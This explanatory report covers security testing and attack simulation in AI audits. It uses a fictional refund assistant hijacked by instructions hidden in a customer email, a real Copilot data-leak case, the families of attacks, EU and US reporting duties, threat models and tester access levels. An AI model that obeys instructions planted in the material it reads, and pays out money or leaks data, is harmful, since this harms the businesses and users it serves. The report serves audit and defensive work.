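# Security testing and attack simulation in AI audit reports

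## What do security testers do to an AI system, and how does it enter an audit?

In an AI audit, people independent of the builders formally assess an AI system, or the company behind it, by checking stated claims or criteria against evidence. Security testing supplies part of that evidence. Testers attack the system under agreed rules, record how it fails, and give the results to the people who must judge whether it is fit for use. The work draws on computer security, where companies have long paid outsiders to break into their networks, and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data.

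A fictional online furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer its support emails. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to the text it receives. It reads each customer's email, looks up the order, writes a reply, and can call a payment tool that issues refunds. One email complains about a scratched table and also contains a passage addressed to the assistant, easy for a human reader to miss, stating that the shop has already approved a full refund. If the assistant treats that passage as an instruction, it pays out money the shop does not owe.

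The system under test in this case is the exact model version together with the shop's settings and written instructions, the inbox, the order database, the payment tool and the safeguards. Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse or attack. Here, they are the refusals that the developer trained into the model, a filter that scans incoming mail, and a rule that any refund above 200 euros waits for an employee. If the shop moves to a newer model or raises the limit to 500 euros, the old test results apply to a different system. The attacker is anyone with an email account who wants money and cannot see inside the model.

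The case is close to real ones. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an office assistant from an actual exercise that could read and send email and access private company data. The danger was that the assistant would follow hidden instructions and send the data to attackers.

### The main families of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack comes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For a reader of audit reports, six families cover most of the ground:

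- An adversarial example is an altered input, such as a doctored stop sign, that makes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) give the wrong answer.
- A jailbreak is an input that someone crafts to make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse.
- Prompt injection places instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and so diverts it from its user's task.
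- In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to change what the model learns.
- Extraction attacks pull out what the owner meant to keep private, either details of the model itself or pieces of the data behind it.
- Ordinary software flaws around the model, such as a badly configured access control, let an attacker in without any need to fool the model.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both usually text, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is its user and wants something the developer forbids, while someone who injects instructions into an email works against the party the assistant serves, here the shop. Injection works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one text, in which nothing reliably marks which instructions it should follow. Usage of the term varies, which matters when comparing reports. Vassilev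 and colleagues also count instructions that a user types in directly as prompt injection, and they call the kind in the shop's inbox "indirect".

Software flaws get less attention in writing about AI than they deserve. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI. If the shop's payment tool accepts refund requests from any computer on the network, a thief does not need to attack the model.

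### Measuring, searching and simulating

Testers who measure adversarial robustness measure how far performance falls under attack. Suppose the assistant decides 96 of 100 ordinary refund requests correctly, but only 70 after the testers add hostile text to each request. The fall of 26 percentage points is a robustness result. To get it, the testers need to run the same fixed set of inputs under normal conditions and under attack.

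A vulnerability assessment searches a system for weaknesses and lists them. The list might include a mail filter that does not scan attachments, an assistant that follows instructions inside a quoted reply, and a payment tool that keeps no log. Each weakness becomes an audit finding, recorded with its evidence, severity and status.

In an attack simulation, more commonly called red teaming, people or programs adopt an attacker's goal and try to reach it by any route the rules allow. The shop's testers might get two weeks, an ordinary customer account, and the goal of extracting 1,000 euros. They may need to combine several weaknesses, or one may be enough.

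A robustness score and a simulated attack can give different results. The score may fall by 26 points, but if the 200-euro limit blocks every large refund, the simulated thief may get nothing unless the team tries six requests for 190 euros each. A fall of only one point may come from the single email that empties the account. A robustness score therefore can't replace a simulation, and a successful simulation doesn't show how many other weaknesses remain.

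Actual exercises often don't fit these definitions neatly. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how people red-team generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Most exercises follow the same steps. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test later models. Participants draw out undesirable behaviour mainly by prompting the system, either by hand or with a program.

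In automated red teaming, a model typically generates attacks on the target and a judge model evaluates the outcome, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The CSET guide is based on a survey of 23 tools and related resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. More than half of those 18 used an AI system as the judge, and none offered explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

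Some tools only run a stored list of prompts. This is closer to a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, than to an attack by someone who changes approach when something fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also notes that automation makes benchmarking and adversarial testing harder to tell apart. "We red-teamed the assistant" might therefore describe two weeks of skilled work or a script run in one evening.

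### What AI red teaming took from computer security

CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* traces the term "red-teaming" to military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which skilled people copy an attacker's methods to try to gain unauthorised access to a particular target. AI testers then adopted the name and the adversarial stance, but much less of the discipline that went with them.

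Sinha and colleagues describe several parts of that discipline. Cyber red teams work from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can reach and spend. Before starting, they agree rules of engagement with the host organisation, covering scope, limits and legal protection. They follow a procedure for telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, and they share many well-maintained tools.

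Published work on AI red teaming barely overlaps with published work on cyber red teaming. In a literature review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, none of 99 papers on AI red teaming reported a pre-engagement, scanning or vulnerability-analysis stage, and none of 69 papers on cyber red teams described a team exploiting an AI component. Commercial teams may do a good deal that nobody writes up, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also describes a "critical disconnect" between best practice in cybersecurity and the current approach to AI.

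A language model can answer the same email differently on two runs, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. A prompt injection that fails nine times may work on the tenth, so a single trial is weak evidence of whether the system can resist it.

Repair is also harder. A programmer who forgot to check an input can add the check, but when the assistant follows instructions in a customer's email, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The behaviour comes from training, and engineers often cannot tell why it occurred by examining the model's internals. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade, and Sinha and colleagues judge that the field has made little progress on robustness. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, since security engineers also deal with flaws they cannot patch. Spectre, a class of weaknesses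 in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block known exploits where they can, make attacks harder, and put other defences around the weak part. For the shop, setting a refund limit outside the model is probably a better use of resources than trying again to train the model not to follow such instructions.

Failure is also harder to define for the assistant than for a server. Someone who breaks into a server either has access or does not, but the assistant might promise the refund in its reply and never issue it, or prepare a refund that an employee then rejects. Testers have to decide which of these outcomes count as a success for the attacker before they see the results. Singh and colleagues also found that practitioners use "attack" inconsistently, sometimes for malicious acts and sometimes for any stress test, including tests for bias or factual error.

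Some researchers conclude from such differences that AI needs its own institutions, with separate centres for disclosing flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They argue that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues disagree, because an attacker takes the easiest path through the whole system, and parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Their argument is convincing for the refund assistant, where the harm happens through a payment tool. It is less convincing when the words themselves are harmful, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in distress. The tester may then need a psychologist more than a network engineer, and the same paper recommends consulting one.

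### Whether an agreed method exists

In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. CSET reported in 2025 that the participants acknowledged that no best practices existed for red teaming or adversarial testing. They mostly agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute this.

NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 has since given the field a common vocabulary. In November 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, their specification for planning and carrying out red teaming, would bear most directly on the workshop's complaint. It reached an early drafting stage in April 2025, and SGS, a testing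 and certification company, still listed it as under development in January 2026 in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

There is little sign of agreement on method. The later CSET guide still found "few established standards or best practices". *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) reports that no standards independent of a particular organisation exist for elite red teaming of AI laboratories. Its concern is narrower than the workshop's: whether laboratories can withstand the most capable attackers. It says that commercial red teaming is generally available for most lesser threats. A shop can buy a test of its refund assistant today, but there is not yet a widely accepted procedure for AI red teaming that it can hold the tester to, so the tester has to explain the method in the test report.

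### Four documents that carry the results

Results from these tests reach the outside world in documents that look similar and do different jobs.

| Document | Author | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Customers, researchers, the public | To describe a model and the tests behind its release |
| External evaluator's report | An outside organisation to which the developer grants access | The developer, and sometimes the public | To check or extend the developer's own assessment |
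| Penetration test report | Security specialists whom the system's owner hires | The owner's engineers and managers | To show how an intruder could get in, so that the owner can fix it |
| Audit opinion | An independent auditor | Boards, executives, regulators; outsiders, often in summary | To judge claims and practices against criteria, with a stated level of confidence |

A system card is the developer's own account, even when outsiders did some of the testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 presents red-teaming results as summary figures, which CSET cites as an example of a common format. Such figures are easy to compare, but they leave out the individual exchanges a reader would need to check them.

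External evaluators get closer to the system. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists three things they do for a developer: confirm its assessments, test its safety claims by different methods, and supply expertise it lacks. The Forum calls the second "robustness" assessment, which readers could easily mistake for measuring a drop in performance. The developer usually keeps considerable control, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

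Penetration testers demonstrate each weakness they report, make a fair case for the risk it poses, and work with the owner on the remedy. They do not have to say whether the company's public statements about its security are true.

That judgement belongs in an audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of the most advanced developers use deep access to confidential material to verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. The report would follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two upper levels are not yet feasible.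 Several of the proposal's many co-authors belong to organisations that carry out such assessments.

In the shop's case, the model's developer may have published a system card with a reassuring figure for prompt injection, obtained without the shop's payment tool attached. Penetration testers may have found the open payment tool but never sent the assistant a hostile email. Neither the system card nor the penetration test report would be enough for an auditor to judge the claim that no email can trigger a refund above 200 euros without an employee's approval. The auditor would therefore commission an attack simulation on the assembled system and check that employees really do review the refunds held for approval. The opinion would also state the conditions under which it holds, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days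 or weeks. Here, those conditions would include the model version, the connected tools and the refund limit.

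## What do laws and standards require to be tested and reported?

The strictest security rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to the most capable general-purpose models, so they don't cover the furniture shop's refund assistant. EU data protection law does require the shop to test regularly how well it protects customers' personal data. But an auditor checking what the law required about prompt injection will have to look mostly at the company that built the underlying model.

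A law or standard can require testers to attack a system without requiring anyone to record the results, send them to an authority, or publish them. Most of the rules below require records of some kind, but few require anyone to publish what the attackers achieved.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A provider is the company that develops or commissions the system and sells it under its own name. Where appropriate, it must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

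Prompt injection is not on that list, but it still seems to fall under Article 15, because an applicant who hides instructions in a CV to fool a screening tool is an outsider trying to change its output. It is less clear whether jailbreaks do. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually authorised to use it, and the wording does not settle whether such a user counts as an unauthorised third party. An auditor who reports on compliance with the article should state which reading the tests followed.

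The word "robustness" can also mislead readers, because machine-learning researchers usually discuss adversarial examples under it, while Article 15 puts them under "cybersecurity". In Article 15, "robustness" means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider can therefore file a robustness report that covers blurred photographs and missing data fields but no attacks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, makes the same division. It accepts recorded tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" as evidence of robustness and lists cybersecurity separately.

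Article 15 requires the system to be resilient to attack but does not expressly require an attack simulation. The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, which requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. In practice, a provider would struggle to show resilience without attacking the system, but the provider must justify how hard it attacked and with what skill.

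The rules on records are more exact. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file for every high-risk system to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the responsible people. For cybersecurity, it requires only the "measures put in place". A provider that has a report on a simulated attack must therefore include it, even if the results are unfavourable, but a provider that never commissioned one can complete the cybersecurity entry by describing its defences.

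Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can demand the provider's technical documentation. An outside certification body also sees it when the Act requires outside assessment, but providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Customers receive instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and, under Article 13, the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested it against. The Act gives the public no right to see the test reports.

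*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the matching ones for general-purpose models. One weakness is visible in the text of Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of security but gives no measure for it. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity.

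### The new dates, and a ban that comes first

The Act's high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety assessment, such as medical devices and toys. Machinery now follows its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by the same date.

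High-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A single sale is enough to qualify, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15 until the design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model is clearly a significant change from a security tester's point of view, but much will depend on whether it counts as one under the rules.

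The EU regulation sets a final date of 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems, in its paragraph on systems that were on the market before the rules began. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an overview by the law firm Cooley, instead presents the date as a new deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities. A ministry that buys a newly launched system in 2029 should not assume that its supplier has another year to comply.

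Another provision may make attack evidence useful much sooner. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's recitals, adequate safeguards demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and the assessment includes foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", which comes close to describing a jailbreak. The provision contains no separate duty to test or report, but a provider whose filter is investigated will want a dated record of who tried to bypass it and the results.

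### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 contains the Act's most direct requirement to attack an AI system. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

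Article 55 requires testing to help identify and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as large effects on the Union market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A customer tricking a shop out of 190 euros is not a systemic risk, so the developer of the shop's model could fully comply with Article 55 without ever testing for refund fraud. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which concerns threats such as theft of the model's parameters. Evidence about that security reveals little about how the model handles a hostile email.

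Annex XI requires these providers to record a detailed description of their evaluation strategies, "including evaluation results". It also requires a detailed description of the measures put in place to conduct internal or external adversarial testing, but does not mention the results of that testing separately. Those results probably must be recorded too, because Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation. A provider would have only a weak argument for describing the red team and omitting what it found. However, the annex does not specify how detailed the results must be, including whether they must cover failed attempts, individual findings or only a total.

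Article 53, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires the provider to keep this documentation up to date and supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Act's confidentiality rules then protect the documentation. Businesses that build on the model get a different set of documents. Annex XII sets their minimum contents, which include intended tasks, architecture and technical integration, but not attack results. The shop would therefore have to negotiate with the developer for its prompt-injection figures.

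These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as have the duties to notify the Commission and report serious incidents, listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change the start dates. Cooley notes that the AI Office's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

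### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European standard the Commission requested for this law. A company that doesn't sign a code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The Omnibus recitals describe codes as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can.

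The transparency chapter of the European Commission's code, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers the documents that every provider of general-purpose AI models must keep. Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the extra records for systemic-risk models. That chapter is far more specific about testing than the Act, as it lists red teaming as an evaluation method and requires signatories to examine whether people can circumvent their safeguards.

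Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it hands over an interim version first. The report must explain how the evaluators ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what they found. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator can use these samples to check whether the judge counted a vague, useless answer as a successful attack, which the regulator could not tell from a summary percentage. Five samples provide little evidence about a failure rate, however.

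Signatories must normally also use qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they search early and publicly but find nobody suitable. The Model Report must include any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. If no independent evaluators took part, the signatory must justify their absence.

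The public gets much less, since signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the signatory may remove whatever would weaken its protections or expose sensitive commercial information. A developer can therefore comply with the code without publishing any attack success rate.

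The AI Office may also see reports that companies were not required to send it. The Omnibus gives it sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. For these systems, it can order access and explanations, require the company to keep data, copy records during an inspection, and appoint independent experts and auditors. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine. Penetration testers who write for a client's engineers should assume that an official may also read their report.

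### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, use third parties in that assessment, and secure the parameters of unreleased models. The statute does not list attacks to test or set a minimum amount of testing.

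By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer can limit this to basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so the report can leave out ordinary fraud, data leaks and prompt injection. The developer may put the required information in a system card instead of a separate document.

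California's SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The EU code allows similar removals from public summaries without requiring an explanation of each one. California's approach is better for readers, who at least learn that something is missing and why. It also means that an auditor can ask for the complete text.

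Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They do not have to include the full red-team report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version agreed with the governor largely follows California's model of published frameworks and summaries, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents to the state. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. That would have been an unusually strong rule for security testing, where a missing setting can make a result impossible to check.

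Two California bills from 2025 concerned the outside assessment of AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill, in that form, required developers to publish attack results. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These would let outsiders examine the testing regularly, though a developer may release several models between audits.

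### Standards and guidance

Standards are binding only when a law, contract or certification scheme adopts them, but they are often more practical than statutes. ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It requires developers to carry out a security assessment, including testing, of everything they release. The organisation that deploys a system must test it again before use, with the developer's support. Both should use independent security testers with relevant skills.

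The same standard also recommends that developers share their test findings with the organisations that deploy their systems, which would help the furniture shop more. The AI Act gives the shop no right to those findings. The shop could write the ETSI standard into its contract and ask for the prompt-injection results on that basis, but the contract would have to make sharing them an obligation, because "should" in a standard marks a recommendation. EN 304 223 is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so meeting it does not create a presumption that a system satisfies Article 15.

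ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 builds on the software-testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, which includes templates for test plans, logs, incident reports and completion reports. An auditor can reuse these templates but has to add the attacker's goal, access and budget, because the series was written for software testing in general. The red-teaming part, 42119-7, would fit better once it is finished. Another part, 42119-8, on the quality of prompt-based text-generating systems, was also on the drafting programme in 2025.

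In the United States, NIST offers voluntary guidance. Its attack taxonomy does not specify test procedures. Its 2024 generative AI profile suggests red teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and several other attacks, but sets no pass mark. A January 2026 NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluations covers how to run such tests and report their results. It is more useful for testing with fixed sets of attack prompts than for testing by a team that changes its approach as it goes.

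### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Test | Document | Submit to an authority | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, before sale; no explicit duty to simulate attacks | Logs and all test reports, dated and signed | On request | No test reports |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Yes, including adversarial testing | Evaluation strategies and results; description of adversarial testing | On request | No adversarial test results |
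| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (signatories) | Yes, normally with outside evaluators | Methods, results and samples | Model Report by market release, with limited delay | Summary where necessary, with removals |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | As the developer's own framework provides | Framework; unredacted originals for five years | Summaries on risk from internal use | Framework; summary of catastrophic-risk results |
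| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As the developer's own framework provides | Framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Framework and summaries |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Yes, by developer and deployer | Security assessment; findings that deployers should receive | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (voluntary) | Guidance on method | Templates through the 29119 series | No | No |

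Both parts of the AI Act, both state laws and the ETSI standard leave the format of attack reports open, so two auditors could test the same model under the same law and produce reports that can't be compared. Annex IV's only format requirements are a date and signature, and SB 53 accepts any document that contains the required information. The Code of Practice specifies the contents in some detail but not the layout. Only the ISO/IEC route provides templates, and they come from ordinary software testing.

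## What must a report say about its scope and the attacker it simulated?

Most laws and standards don't prescribe the layout of an attack report, so its authors decide what readers learn before the first result. Suppose the furniture shop's testers report that they obtained no unauthorised refund in 400 attempts. That result is meaningless if they tested a copy of the assistant that had no payment tool, because that copy could not issue refunds.

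### Facts to record before the results

The right-hand column below shows what the shop's testers might write. Some researchers propose putting such facts on an "audit card", a short standard summary of an audit's conditions.

| Field | What to record | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim or risk under test | Whether emails can trigger refunds the shop does not owe |
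| Version and settings | Exact model version, written instructions, memory, data sources | Model release and instruction file, each with its version number |
| Safeguards | Each one, on or off | Trained refusals, mail filter and 200-euro rule all on |
| Tools | Each connected tool, live or simulated | Copy of the order database; payment tool in test mode |
| Dates | First and last day, and any change in between | 8 to 19 June 2026, no changes |
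| Testers | Names, skills, who pays them, other ties | Two-person security company on a fixed fee, no other business with the shop |
| Access | Everything the testers could see or change | One customer account, no view of the shop's instructions |
| Effort | Hours, attempts, computing | 120 hours, 400 emails, 90 euros of computing |
| Exclusions | Each omission and its reason | Email attachments, for lack of time |

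UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that members of an international network of such bodies agree that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run any tests, and refer to it in their report. Otherwise, testers who fail to get money out could present the same two-week test as a successful check on data leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also register their metrics and success criteria in advance, as scientists do in some fields. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's federal industry department, also recommends reporting the context of use, including whether the test represents a typical user or a malicious one.

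The report should list the settings beside the model's version number because a company can relax a filter, connect a new tool, or send some customers to a different model at certain times of day without changing that number. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift". Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises testers to reproduce production conditions and to reach the system the way its users do. The shop can't fully follow this advice because it doesn't want a test to pay out real money, so its testers should say that the payment tool ran in test mode and name any check that test mode skips.

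Reasons for exclusions deserve more attention than they usually get. Brundage and colleagues list limited resources, a risk that does not apply, and denial of access as examples. If the testers left out attachments because they ran out of time, the shop can pay for another week. If the shop refused to let them send attachments, a reader should wonder why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields already do.

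### Writing the threat model

A written threat model should cover the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, skill and budget, so that readers can judge whether the test was realistic.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a real case similar to the shop's. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an outside email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant leak private data. The attacker only needed to be able to email the victim. A threat model in which the attacker had a stolen staff password would have described a much harder attack than the one that worked.

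For the refund assistant, the threat model could read as follows:

| Element | Simulated attacker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain at least 1,000 euros in refunds that the shop does not owe |
| Access | One customer account and several email addresses; no staff account, and no direct access to the database or payment tool |
| Knowledge | Knows that an AI system reads support emails and has read the public refund policy; does not know the shop's written instructions or the 200-euro rule |
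| Skill | Can follow published research on prompt injection and write a simple script; cannot train a model |
| Budget | Two weeks, 400 emails and 500 euros, including furniture bought to create genuine orders |

Changing any line can change the result. For instance, if the goal were any wrong refund, one payment of 15 euros would count as success.

The budget matters because the assistant's responses vary. Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 20 emails has about an 18% chance of at least one success, while one who sends 400 has about a 98% chance. Testers who stopped at 20 would probably have reported no successful attacks on the same assistant.

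The report should also name the attackers that the testers did not simulate, such as a dishonest employee or a criminal who has broken into the model developer's network. A threat model also does not cover every way to lose money. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation from accidental security failures and from models that misbehave without any outside attacker. An assistant could pass every test that simulates a thief and still overpay customers because it misreads honest complaints.

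### Results with the safeguards switched off

Testers sometimes ask, with good reason, for a model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need such versions to establish an upper bound on a system's risk, because testing them shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. One kind is a "helpful-only" model, which does what the user asks without the usual refusals. The results measure what the model can do, not how often an attack on the shop's own assistant would succeed.

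Only a test of the assembled system can establish the second figure, because the first doesn't show whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose every attack works with all safeguards off, and the mail filter and the trained refusals each stop 80% of attacks when used alone. If the two safeguards fail independently, 4% of attacks get past both. But if both miss the same cleverly written emails, 20% get through.

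"Safeguards off" is also too vague for a report. A developer can disable a separate filter without changing the model. Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so testing without them requires a different version, which may differ from the product in other ways. A report should name each safeguard and state whether it was disabled, weakened or left in place. Even then, the result is an upper bound only if the testers were skilled enough to draw out what the model can do.

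Such results come closest to describing a real attack when someone steals the model. Brundage and colleagues note that a thief with the weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) can run the model without the company's protections. The shop's thief can only send emails, so the relevant figure for that case is the one with every safeguard on.

### What each level of access lets testers find

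The access testers have determines which weaknesses they can find, but it also creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues set out three levels of access for evaluators of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. They drew on three workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts. Google supported the project. They describe their risk ratings as indicative.

| Access level | What testers get | What it helps them find | Main security risks |
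|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and refusals, with basic documentation | Weaknesses that show from outside | Jailbreaks; use of the answers to train a copy of the model |
| AL2, grey-box | Probabilities behind the answers, system instructions, some fine-tuning (further training), and details of training and safeguards | Abilities and weaknesses that ordinary questions miss | Removal of safeguards through fine-tuning; leaks of known weaknesses |
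| AL3, white-box | Weights, internal computations, training data and design documents | Causes of behaviour; probably the most accurate view of risk | Theft of the whole model; lasting changes to it |

Black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions shape which ones they try. They may also mistake the cause of what they see. If the assistant ignores a hostile email, the shop's testers cannot tell from outside whether the model resisted the instruction or the mail filter removed it. With internal logs, they could quickly find out, and the shop would know which safeguard it needs to keep on.

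Access to the weights lets testers examine the computations behind an answer, but it is also the access developers have most reason to fear giving. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model's internals to be the riskiest type of access overall, because a malicious user could alter the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

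They rate simple querying among the least risky types of access overall, but as a high risk for jailbreaks. That rating is a weak reason to refuse testers access to a product already on sale, since any customer can send the same queries. It matters more for an unreleased model. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers' credentials expire automatically at every level of access, because a forgotten account is useful to an intruder whatever access it gives.

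A report should list what the testers could see and change, whichever access label it uses, because researchers use the labels differently. Brundage and colleagues describe a "black-box" arrangement that includes the model's raw scores for possible next words and a view of its written reasoning, while Hurel and colleagues count the raw scores and the unedited reasoning as grey-box access.

The report should also distinguish the testers' access from the attacker's. The shop might show its testers the assistant's written instructions to save them a week of guessing. If they then find an attack, they should check whether it still works for someone who has never read those instructions. Otherwise the shop may spend money fixing a weakness that the attacker in its threat model would be unlikely to find.

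### Who the testers are and who pays them

Readers cannot always find out who tested a system. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and outside evaluators mostly work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that some evaluators are never publicly named. The AI Evaluator Forum is trying to change this with AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

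AEF-1 covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their payment must not depend on the results, and they choose their own methods and success criteria instead of checking only those the company selected.

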